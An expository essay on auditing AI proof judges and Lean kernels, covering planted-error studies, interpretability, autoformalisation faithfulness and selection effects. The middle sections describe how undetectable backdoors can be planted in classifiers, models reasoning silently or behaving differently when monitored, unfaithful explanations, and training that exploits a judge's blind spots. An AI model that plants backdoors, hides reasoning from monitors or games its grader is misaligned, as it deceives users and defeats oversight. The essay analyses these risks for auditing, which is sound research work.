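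Other researchers plant errors in papers so that they know what a checker should find. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) put 357 errors into copies of 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning. The errors ranged from a flipped sign in a minor term to an abstract that contradicted the paper. When the prompt only asked for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. The best results from any system were 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning.

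Detailed instructions helped most models, partly by changing how the models worked. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, found 29% of the astrophysics errors with the short prompt, when it just read each paper and replied, and 61% with the long one, when it wrote Python scripts to check calculations. Even with the long prompt, it never retrieved the cited papers, although it could have. The researchers' own system always retrieves them, and it found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27% for Claude Code.

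They also ran the systems on clean copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the criticisms were clearly false. Mathematical criticisms were false much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A module from the researchers' own reviewing system decided which of these were false, so its mistakes affect the figures too. Still, an author who gets a mathematical objection from an AI should check it before rewriting a proof.

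In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were deletions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that all measures and exclusions had been reported, and no system flagged the omission. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) got a similar result across eight fields. The best system found 72% of the errors, and six models combined found 83%.

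Combining models therefore finds more errors, but it also produces more false alarms. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, a model lists ten possible problems in each run and has a 10% chance of including the serious one. A person who runs it ten times may have to read about 100 comments to find that problem. When Nguyen and colleagues offered their system to the public, users liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked, and complained mostly about false alarms and trivial points.

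### Compared with human referees

Human referees set a low standard for finding errors. In the controlled trials that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites, they found between a quarter and a third of the flaws that researchers had planted, and training them helped little. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), which reports on AI checks of published papers, adds that few referees in economic theory read the proofs, based on its author's experience. The trials and the AI tests used different papers, so the referees' 30% and the AI's 71% are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large.

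Published papers seem to contain many mistakes that referees missed. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published AI papers, most often in mathematics and formulas. The average is the checker's own count, so it includes any false alarms.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison. In the study, 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of the same 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals, none of them mathematics papers. The scientists judged 92.3% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 86.2% for GPT-5.2 and 79.1% for the worst human reviewer. They judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human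 reviewer. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, which may have helped them by leaving out weaker points, though the researchers regard the limit as a handicap.

The strongest case for learned judges is that, unlike a kernel, they can read a paper as its author wrote it and comment on whether the evidence supports the conclusion or an experiment is missing. They can do this in fields such as psychology and astrophysics, where a formal version would be hard even to define. After using Google's tool, 31% of the ICML respondents ran new experiments. In Kim and colleagues' study, about a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made, and the scientists judged 82% of these to be correct.

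However, the AI reviewers were much more alike than the human ones. In the pairs that Kim and colleagues compared, two AI reviewers made the same criticism 21% of the time, and two humans only 3%. Three AI reviewers together raised 46% of the points that the human reviewers had made. Replacing one human referee with an AI would have reduced variety only slightly, but a journal that replaced all three would have lost about half of the points its human referees made.

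## What it takes to audit a verdict

Auditing a verdict means finding out whether it deserves belief without taking the checker's word for it. There are three ways to do this:

1. Read the rule. The auditor studies the procedure that produces the verdicts and works out whether it could accept bad work.
2. Recheck the verdict. The auditor takes the certificate for one acceptance and repeats the check with a separate program.
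3. Measure the errors. The auditor gives the checker work of known quality and counts its mistakes.

Lean's kernel can be audited in three ways. Anyone can read its source code and typing rules, anyone can export a proof term and check it with Nanoda, and the Lean Kernel Arena tests kernels on a collection of files. One kind of audit can catch what another misses. For instance, people who read the kernel's code overlooked the gap behind the Collatz file, but the current version of Nanoda would have rejected that file.

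With a learned judge, only the third works as it does for a kernel. Anyone can download an open model such as GPT-OSS-120B and look at its billions of numbers, but they are not a written rule for accepting proofs. Running the judge again does not recheck the verdict either, because a matching result shows only that the model tends to give that verdict, which may still be wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that even the explanation can change from one run to the next.

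### The argument that nobody can audit a learned acceptance

These differences suggest an argument with four premises:

1. To audit an acceptance, someone must read the checker's rule, recheck the verdict, or know the error rate for work of this kind.
2. Nobody can read the rule by which a trained model accepts proofs.
3. A learned judge leaves no record from which anyone can recheck its verdict.
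4. An error rate measured on test proofs does not apply to a proof that reached the reader because the judge accepted it.

If all four are true, nobody can audit a learned judge's acceptance of such a proof.

One objection to the first premise is that an expert can read the proof to see whether the acceptance was right. But the expert would then be doing the work that the judge was supposed to save.

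Another objection is that human referees fail the same test. Nobody can read the rule a referee applies, and a referee's report is not a certificate, yet mathematicians rely on referees. The premise still holds, because it is only about whether people can audit a verdict. But the objection does show that people sometimes have good reason to use a checker they cannot audit, especially when later readers may catch its mistakes.

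### Looking inside a judge

Interpretability research, which studies the internal computations behind a model's answers, challenges the second premise. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) identifies patterns in judges' internal states that go with biased scores. A method based on these patterns predicted judges' failures on three unfamiliar benchmarks with an AUC of 0.82. This means it would rate a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

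*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) ranks 50 judges in two ways, by their verdicts and by preferences that researchers read from the models' internals. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the two rankings agreed at 0.58 on one benchmark and 0.20 on another, which uses deliberately misleading examples. A benchmark score based on verdicts can therefore leave out a good deal of what a judge has computed.

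As of 2026, interpretability researchers can locate some influences on a judge's score and identify verdicts that should be rechecked. They cannot show that the judge has no other biases or give a rule that predicts its verdict on an unfamiliar proof. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that draws on 25 expert interviews, concludes that today's methods for overseeing AI will probably become less reliable and that newer ones are not yet mature enough to compensate.

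AISI's Jordan Taylor gives a more favourable personal view of current auditing. He writes that when researchers give a model a hidden goal that the model is aware of, auditors can usually find it, partly by examining the model's internals. But finding a planted goal is easier than showing that a judge has no flaws.

### Undetectable backdoors

For some models, reading the weights provably cannot reveal whether there is a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loan applications. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor and keep a secret key to it. With the key, it could reverse the classifier's decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount. The bank would find nothing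 wrong when it tested the classifier on ordinary applications.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient, in the usual cryptographic sense, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The result has two main versions, for auditors with different access.

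The first version concerns an auditor who can only submit inputs and see the answers. It works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company adds a signature verifier to the classifier. The verifier treats part of each input as a message and part as a possible signature, and it overrides the classifier's normal answer if the signature is valid. Without the key, an auditor cannot feasibly find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, an auditor who can inspect the model might notice the verifier.

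The second version defeats even an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network that computes

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Here x is the input as a list of numbers, and each gᵢ is a random list of the same length. The expression ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The shifts bᵢ are also random, and training determines only the weights wᵢ. The sign of the sum, plus or minus, is the decision.

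The dishonest company picks a secret list k and chooses the gᵢ so that they look random but each ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input therefore moves each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The sum then changes sign, which reverses the decision.

To detect this, an auditor would have to tell the chosen gᵢ from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can do so if certain lattice problems are hard. These problems involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, and cryptographers use them to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A similar construction for another simple network assumes instead that it is hard to find a hidden pattern in random data.

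The company can otherwise train the network exactly as agreed. A proof that the company ran the right program on the right data would help the bank only if the bank also had a guarantee about the random numbers.

The theorem supports the second premise when a judge comes from a supplier the user does not trust. It does not show that ordinary models have backdoors, because someone has to plant them. An honestly trained classifier would look the same to the auditor as a backdoored one, so the theorem is consistent with every judge now in use being free of backdoors. It also provides no information about how often a judge accepts ordinary flawed proofs.

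The version of the backdoor that stays hidden from an auditor who has the weights also applies only to networks with one hidden layer, where training doesn't change the random part. Training a large language model adjusts all its layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor of this kind, planted in a network's random starting values, could survive such training.

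Later work has narrowed the threat. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can teach the model a secret trigger rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. But the defender needs examples of the trigger and may not have any. The result also does not cover an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers, as the dishonest company does.

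A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a classifier's answers over slightly altered copies of an input can cancel the effect of an attacker's small changes to that input. The user has to know roughly how large those changes are, and averaging over larger changes makes the classifier less accurate.

### What a judge's reasons are worth

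Many judges explain their verdicts, which is the obvious objection to the third premise. But an explanation can serve as a certificate only if it is enough to establish the verdict. *C2-Faith* (2026) distinguishes two flaws in reasoning, steps that do not follow from earlier ones and necessary steps that are missing. If a judge accepts a proof and writes that "the second case follows by symmetry", the remark may be true, but the reader still has to check the symmetry.

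A rejection is easier to support than an acceptance, because one counterexample or false step is enough. An acceptance covers every step, so a sufficient explanation would have to be about as long as a complete proof. If the judge wrote that explanation in a form a program could check, the program's verdict would replace the judge's.

An auditor also wants to know whether the stated reasons led to the verdict. The reasons most likely to have done so are in the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, because the answer depends on that text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, treats this text as part of the model's computation, shaped in training by whether it leads to rewarded answers.

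Explanations a model gives afterwards are less reliable. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers added text to models' reasoning that gave a reason to leave out an expected item. The added text affected the answers, but when asked why the item was missing, the models tended not to mention that reason.

Explanations can also change while the verdict stays the same. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models to compare summaries of the same document, often two paraphrases with the same content. Some summaries had false labels about their origin. When the false label did not change the verdict, about 43% of one model's explanations still used language that fitted the label. The figure was between 25% and 35% for another model and 10% or less for the other three.

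The judges became much steadier under a stricter procedure, in which they first wrote notes with quotations and then scored the summaries from those notes alone. Correcting a false label changed the verdict in 76% to 85% of cases when judges had answered directly, but in only 5% to 22% when they had used fixed notes. These results come from small models judging summaries, which, unlike proofs, have no single correct verdict.

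Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give the best recent evidence that explanations are informative. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question, first without its explanation and then with it. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

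(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised the predictors' accuracy from 80% to 84%, for example, the score would be 4/20, or 20%. The models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that its explanations draw on some information about itself that is unavailable to others.

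However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test for judges of proofs, but one would be easy to design. If a judge's explanation for accepting a proof is that a certain lemma covers all the cases, a researcher could weaken that lemma and see whether the judge then rejects the proof.

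Faithfulness is difficult to measure. A common test gives a model a hint and counts its reasoning as unfaithful if it uses the hint without saying so. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Researchers often use a learned judge to decide whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. One such judge in that paper agreed with people 80% of the time, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real. Measured faithfulness therefore depends partly on the judge, as the title of *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) indicates.

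Newer models also need to write down less of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without any written working. The earlier models tested solved problems that take those students about 6 minutes. A judge with this ability could settle a fairly hard step of a proof without writing anything about it.

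The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links unwritten reasoning to better base models and to some changes in their architecture, and concludes that monitoring models by reading their written reasoning will become harder. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about such monitoring. It proposes five measures, including how readable and how faithful the written reasoning is, and finds that none of the three companies reports all five.

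The third premise therefore holds. A judge's reasons can help a reader find weak points and predict what the judge will do, but nobody can use them to recheck an acceptance without redoing much of the mathematics.

### Error rates under selection

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of flawed proofs, and a model makes 100 flawed attempts to prove a theorem. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one attempt is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The measured 2% rate is accurate for each attempt, but the reader sees only an attempt that passed. To keep the chance of a false acceptance below 5% over 100 attempts, the judge would have to accept no more than about one flawed proof in 2,000.

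Selection also changes which problems produce acceptances. In a made-up example, half of a model's attempts are correct on 50 easy problems, and none are correct on 50 hard ones. The judge accepts 95% of correct proofs and 2% of wrong ones. In one version the model tries each problem once, and in the other it tries each problem until the judge accepts a proof or it has made 100 attempts.

| | One attempt per problem | Up to 100 attempts per problem |
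|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted | about 24 | about 49 |
| Wrong proofs accepted | 1.5 on average | about 44 |
| Share of acceptances that are correct | 94% | 52% |

The judge is the same in both columns, but with more attempts it accepts wrong proofs of most of the hard problems. A reader who knows only the judge's error rate cannot tell which column applies, so an author who reports an acceptance should also report the number of attempts.

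These calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent, but often they are not. In an extreme case, a judge might accept every wrong proof for 2% of theorems and reject every wrong proof for the rest. It would still accept 2% of wrong proofs on average, but 100 wrong attempts per theorem would get a proof accepted for only 2% of theorems, instead of the 87% expected if errors were independent. On those 2%, asking the judge again would never reveal the mistake.

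Shared mistakes between judges matter here too. If a second judge also accepts 2% of wrong proofs and its errors are independent of the first judge's, both accept only 0.04% of wrong proofs, and the chance that at least one of 100 wrong proofs passes both is about 4%. If the second judge instead accepts half of the wrong proofs that the first one accepts, both accept 1%, and the chance rises to about 63%.

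Training a model against a judge is a more powerful form of selection. The developer rewards the model whenever the judge accepts its proof, so the model learns to write whatever the judge accepts and can apply this to new problems. Suppose that 1% of a model's wrong proofs contain a kind of gap that the judge always misses, and that the judge accepts about 1% of the other wrong proofs. The judge then accepts about 2% of all wrong proofs. If training makes half of the wrong proofs contain this gap, that rate rises to about 50% without any change in the judge.

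*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) and many other studies have found that features of a text unrelated to its correctness can sway learned judges. A model trained on a judge's scores therefore has plenty to exploit, and it can learn to do so without anyone intending it, because training rewards anything that raises the score.

The fourth premise is therefore right about error rates from a fixed test set. But a user can also measure errors after selection, by having experts read a random sample of the proofs the judge accepted. In the example with up to 100 attempts, a sample of 50 accepted proofs would contain about 24 wrong ones, enough to reveal the problem.

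Such a sample has to be random, and the user must repeat the exercise when the authors, the problems or the models change. The judge must also behave the same way when nobody is checking. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found models sometimes perform differently when someone is monitoring them. It is unclear whether this affects judges of proofs.

The argument therefore proves less than it seems to. An auditor can find out how often a judge's acceptances are correct in a particular stream of work but, without reading the proof, cannot tell whether a particular acceptance is correct.

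### Trust in kernels is also inductive

A defender of learned judges can reply that most people do not audit kernels either. Few Lean users have read the kernel, and nobody has read its whole trusted base, down to the design of the processor. Most users trust Lean because it has a good record and experts vouch for it. This trust is inductive, based on past performance, and a judge with an equally good record would seem to deserve it too.

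The soundness bugs of 2026 showed that code can be public without anyone having read it carefully. A kernel's good record on ordinary proofs is also weak evidence of how it will handle proofs from an attacker.

Checking a specific doubt about a verdict works differently for proof kernels and AI judges. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, their developers can find the first node in the proof where they disagree and check both results against the written rule. For example, a kernel that accepted a proof of p where the rule requires a proof of q would clearly be wrong. If two AI judges disagree about whether a case follows by symmetry, there is no written rule to consult, so someone has to work out the mathematics.

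A kernel's record is also much easier to check than a judge's. The verified kernel con-leche can quickly recheck all of Mathlib, so a false theorem that the official kernel accepted by accident would go unnoticed only if con-leche accepted it too. Checking a judge's record on the same amount of mathematics would require experts to read all the proofs.

When developers fix a kernel bug, they can run the new version on old proofs to see which ones relied on the bug. A developer who retrains a judge can also run it on old proofs, but a changed verdict may be a correction or a new mistake. The developer must also measure the retrained judge's error rate again.

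Independent proof checkers offer some protection against a dishonest supplier. If someone hid a backdoor in a kernel, a false proof that exploited it would fail in a separately written kernel without the same flaw. A second AI judge might disagree with a judge that has a backdoor, but it might also disagree with one that doesn't, so the disagreement would not reveal which judge was at fault.

The two kinds of checker are most alike in their hardware and system software, which users trust almost entirely on its record. They differ most in how a user can audit a single verdict. A kernel's user can recheck it without understanding the proof, but a judge's user cannot do the same.

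## Whether the formal check covers what the person wrote

A kernel's verdict, and any recheck of it, covers only the formal version of a piece of work. Usually someone first writes the theorem and its argument in prose, and then an AI translates them into Lean. This is called *autoformalisation*, and a translation is *faithful* if it means the same as the original.

A translation can go wrong in the statement or in the argument.

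### Four questions to ask of a Lean repository

In Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of a faulty statement. He defines in Lean the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles the definition anyway, because writing down a false claim breaks no rule.

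Buzzard proposes four questions for anyone who hears that Lean has checked a theorem:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Software can do most of the work on the last three, though it sometimes needs a very large computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Matching the statements is different because someone has to understand both versions.

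Artificial Wasteland, a website written by an AI model, applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files and reported the results in *The Footprint Moved*. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems listed an axiom that the site's pages had left out. The most common fault was in the prose, where thirteen descriptions of results overstated what the files proved. AI agents compared the descriptions with the files, so they may have missed others.

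OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of October 2026 have the same problem on a larger scale. Around 45% came with some Lean code. Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, or 13%, the code does not even contain a statement of the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers this result impressive, but it is not the conjecture, and OpenAI never claimed it was. He suspects that OpenAI published while some formalisations were unfinished.

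None of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had Lean code. According to Voss (2026), in *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error*, one wrong sign had carried over into two dependent proofs. Lean is good at catching wrong signs, so the withdrawals are some evidence that manuscripts with code are safer. The evidence is weak because more than half of the manuscripts had no code, and the three withdrawn papers share one error and so count as a single case.

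In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that a smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have its smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many such spaces exist, but the accepted theorem does not cover that claim.

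### Which mistakes survive

Small changes to a statement can make it false or trivial. The table gives examples from Buzzard, *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), and *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026).

| Intended theorem | Change in the formal version | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, for positive whole numbers | Allows zero | False |
| A continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum | Omits "nonempty" | False for the empty set |
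| The same theorem | Requires only that for each point y there is a point x with f(y) ≤ f(x) | Trivially true, since x can be y |
| A nonempty set of invertible matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity | Omits "invertible" | False, because Mathlib sets the inverse of a non-invertible matrix to 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition |

People usually discover that a statement is false when they try to prove it and fail, but a trivial statement is easy to prove and so looks like a success. If an AI writes both the statement and the proof and revises them until Lean accepts them, the mistakes most likely to remain are therefore the ones that make the theorem easier to prove.

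The mistake can also be in a definition that the statement uses. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-written library, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

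He thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. If one of the definitions described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This argument doesn't work for every mistake, though. If a definition were so loose that it let in extra groups, the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would still be true, and would be easier to prove.

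A conjecture has no proof to test its definitions, so a reader has to rely on whoever has read them. For example, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code beyond Mathlib.

### Definition holes

Comparator, the tool that checks whether a solution proves the same statement as a trusted challenge, also supports challenges in which the solver fills in a blank definition, called a *definition hole*. Definition holes are useful when the task is to find something, such as a number greater than 37, and prove that it has the required property.

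Some holes let the solver avoid the question. Lean's documentation gives the example of a challenge meant to make the solver determine whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is true. The solver must supply a proposition P and prove that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when P does. The challenge's author expects P to be "true" or "false", but the solver can define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself. The theorem then becomes "the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true", which has a one-step proof.

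Comparator would accept this answer, because it checks only that the definition has the right name and type and uses permitted axioms. The documentation therefore requires another verifier, possibly a person, for every solution that fills a hole. For a yes-or-no question, the author can avoid the hole by posting the claim and its negation as separate challenges and asking for a proof of either one.

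### How often AI translations change the meaning

Whether formal code compiles is a poor guide to whether it matches what the person wrote. *Sage* (2026) lists faults that the compiler does not detect, including dropped conditions, empty placeholder definitions, and statements that give away the answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap on 227 statements from four university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges both gave it at least 9 out of 10. This rule agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 91.5% of a random sample of 59 cases.

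When GPT-5.2 made a single attempt at each statement, only 54 translations compiled, but the judges accepted 45 of them. When it received Lean's error messages and could retry, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. Feedback nearly tripled the number accepted, but it also raised the number that compiled and were rejected from 9 to 76. In a version with additional tools, 198 compiled, and people confirmed that at least 54 of these (27%) had the wrong meaning.

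Newer models do much better. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra's translations compiled for 94.3% of the statements and Claude Opus 5.5's for 96.0%. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of these translations, but two AI models reviewed the 54 more closely and classified only four as translation errors. The error rate among compiling translations was therefore 0.5% for Astra and 1.4% for Opus.

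These two figures are lower bounds, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Opus was also one of the reviewers. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen them in training. Still, these problems are too small to explain the improvement over earlier models.

A judge's rejections also become less reliable when errors are rarer, as its acceptances do when correct proofs are rarer. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of right ones. If 30% of the translations are wrong, about 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1% are wrong, about 8% of its rejections are correct. So if translators keep improving and the judge doesn't, most of its rejections will eventually be mistaken.

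Textbook statements are easiest to translate when they use only well-known concepts. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) collected about 52,000 items from 103 graduate textbooks and tested open models on them. The best models correctly translated 9.8% of theorem statements and 16.7% of definitions, but only 2.6% of the roughly 700 items that depend on the longest chains of earlier definitions. These figures are rough, because the judge that decided which translations were faithful was right about 75% to 80% of the time on a separate test. The models were also much weaker than GPT-6 Astra. But a stronger model would still have to define any concept that Mathlib lacks before stating a theorem about it, and it can make a mistake in each definition.

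Meta's attempt to translate whole books shows that a claimed success rate can be far from the real one. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had turned 26 mathematics textbooks into 45,000 Lean declarations. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who examined the results. Meta's paper reported that its system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. In a book on algebraic geometry, Brian Nugent found that the system had succeeded only with results already in Mathlib. Meta had checked faithfulness mainly by asking other AIs.

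### A wrong proof that becomes a right one

Bastounis and colleagues also give an example in which the statement is right. The theorem is that if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The person's proof gives −1 as a double root and 1 as a single root, so it factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². It then concludes that p(x) is never negative because neither factor is.

Both steps are wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the claimed factorisation equals −1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The theorem is still true, because the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), where the square is never negative and x + 1 is not negative when x ≥ −1.

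The researchers gave the wrong proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument in Lean so that it compiled. The model worked out the correct roots and wrote a correct proof, which Lean accepted. This proved the theorem, but the person's proof was still wrong. A teacher who marked homework this way would give the student full marks.

In the usual procedure, an AI revises a formal proof until Lean accepts it, using the person's original proof as a guide. If the original is wrong, no faithful translation can pass, so the AI can succeed only by changing the argument. Lean's kernel cannot detect this change, because Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal.

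A model can also change a correct proof when formalizing it. In another example from Bastounis and colleagues, the theorem is that if a matrix A is symmetric, meaning it stays the same when its rows and columns are swapped, then the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative. The person's proof first changes coordinates so that A is diagonal. The model skipped this step and used the symmetry directly to show that the sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. Both proofs are valid, but Lean's acceptance of the model's proof provides no evidence that the person changed coordinates correctly.

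The same thing could happen with OpenAI's usual order of work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how people and the model prepared the manuscripts before the model formalised each argument. OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of both the manuscripts and the formal proofs. But if the model repaired a step while formalising it, the mistake could remain in the manuscript.

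### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI proved that some solutions blow up in finite time, which means a smooth flow stops being smooth. It published a long paper with a Lean proof, and Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two.

Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns an equation Nφ = F for functions that repeat in two directions. N is a fixed combination of derivatives, F is a known smooth function with average zero, and φ is the solution. The lemma limits the size of φ and its derivatives up to order m, using the size of F and its derivatives. The paper and the closest Lean theorem differ in the number of derivatives of F that they need:

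- Paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ᵣ is the largest value reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order r, and C and K are constants that depend on m.

The difference comes from the proofs, which both split F into waves of different frequencies and add up their contributions. With four extra derivatives, the contribution of a wave with frequency k shrinks at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)³, which is fast enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof uses a sum with a fourth power instead, so it needs a fifth derivative. This extra assumption about F makes its result weaker.

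A second mismatch affects a bound on pressure in the paper's proof that a solution is unique. The Lean bound includes a quantity that the paper's bound does not, and the Lean proof uses different inequalities. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two bounds cannot easily be compared.

The comparison makes no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. The paper's bound with four derivatives may well be right, and its brief argument is standard. The comparison shows only that the Lean theorems it covers don't confirm it.

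This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether solutions can blow up, because Lean accepted that theorem. It matters more to a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in other work and assumes Lean has checked it.

The comparison was slow to do by hand, but GPT-6 Astra described each mismatch in a little over three minutes when the researchers told it which passage concerned them. They knew where to look and checked its answers themselves, so this doesn't show how many mismatches a model would find in the whole paper.

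### A theorem about ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can always translate mathematics faithfully, however good it becomes. Their example is an imaginary textbook with a numbered list of all polynomials in a certain number of variables with whole-number coefficients. The author picks polynomial number e, which takes a number n and k further unknowns. The author then defines three things:

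1. The number nₑ is the smallest natural number n for which the equation pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers.
2. The number rₑ is 1/(nₑ + 1).
3. The claim is that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1.

The claim is school algebra if nₑ exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, nₑ does not exist and the text refers to nothing. The researchers call this an ambiguity and require a faithful translator to detect it and refuse to translate.

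Their theorem is that if k is at least 9, no algorithm can determine for every e whether nₑ exists. This remains true even if the algorithm can use an *oracle* for the halting problem, an imaginary device that can always determine whether a given program will eventually stop.

The proof turns programs into polynomials:

1. Earlier work on Hilbert's tenth problem showed that for any program, one can construct an equation with nine unknowns that has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n.
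2. For that equation, nₑ exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.
3. No algorithm can determine this for every program, even with the oracle. One could ask the oracle about each input in turn, but if the program stops on all of them, the search never ends.

The researchers make the problem harder without limit by adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of nₑ. This is what they mean when they call faithful autoformalisation harder than any computational problem.

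The result assumes a translator that, for every polynomial on an infinite list, gives either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none exists. It does not apply to a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know" or asks the author. A translator could also state the existence of nₑ as an assumption in the Lean theorem, where a reader would see it.

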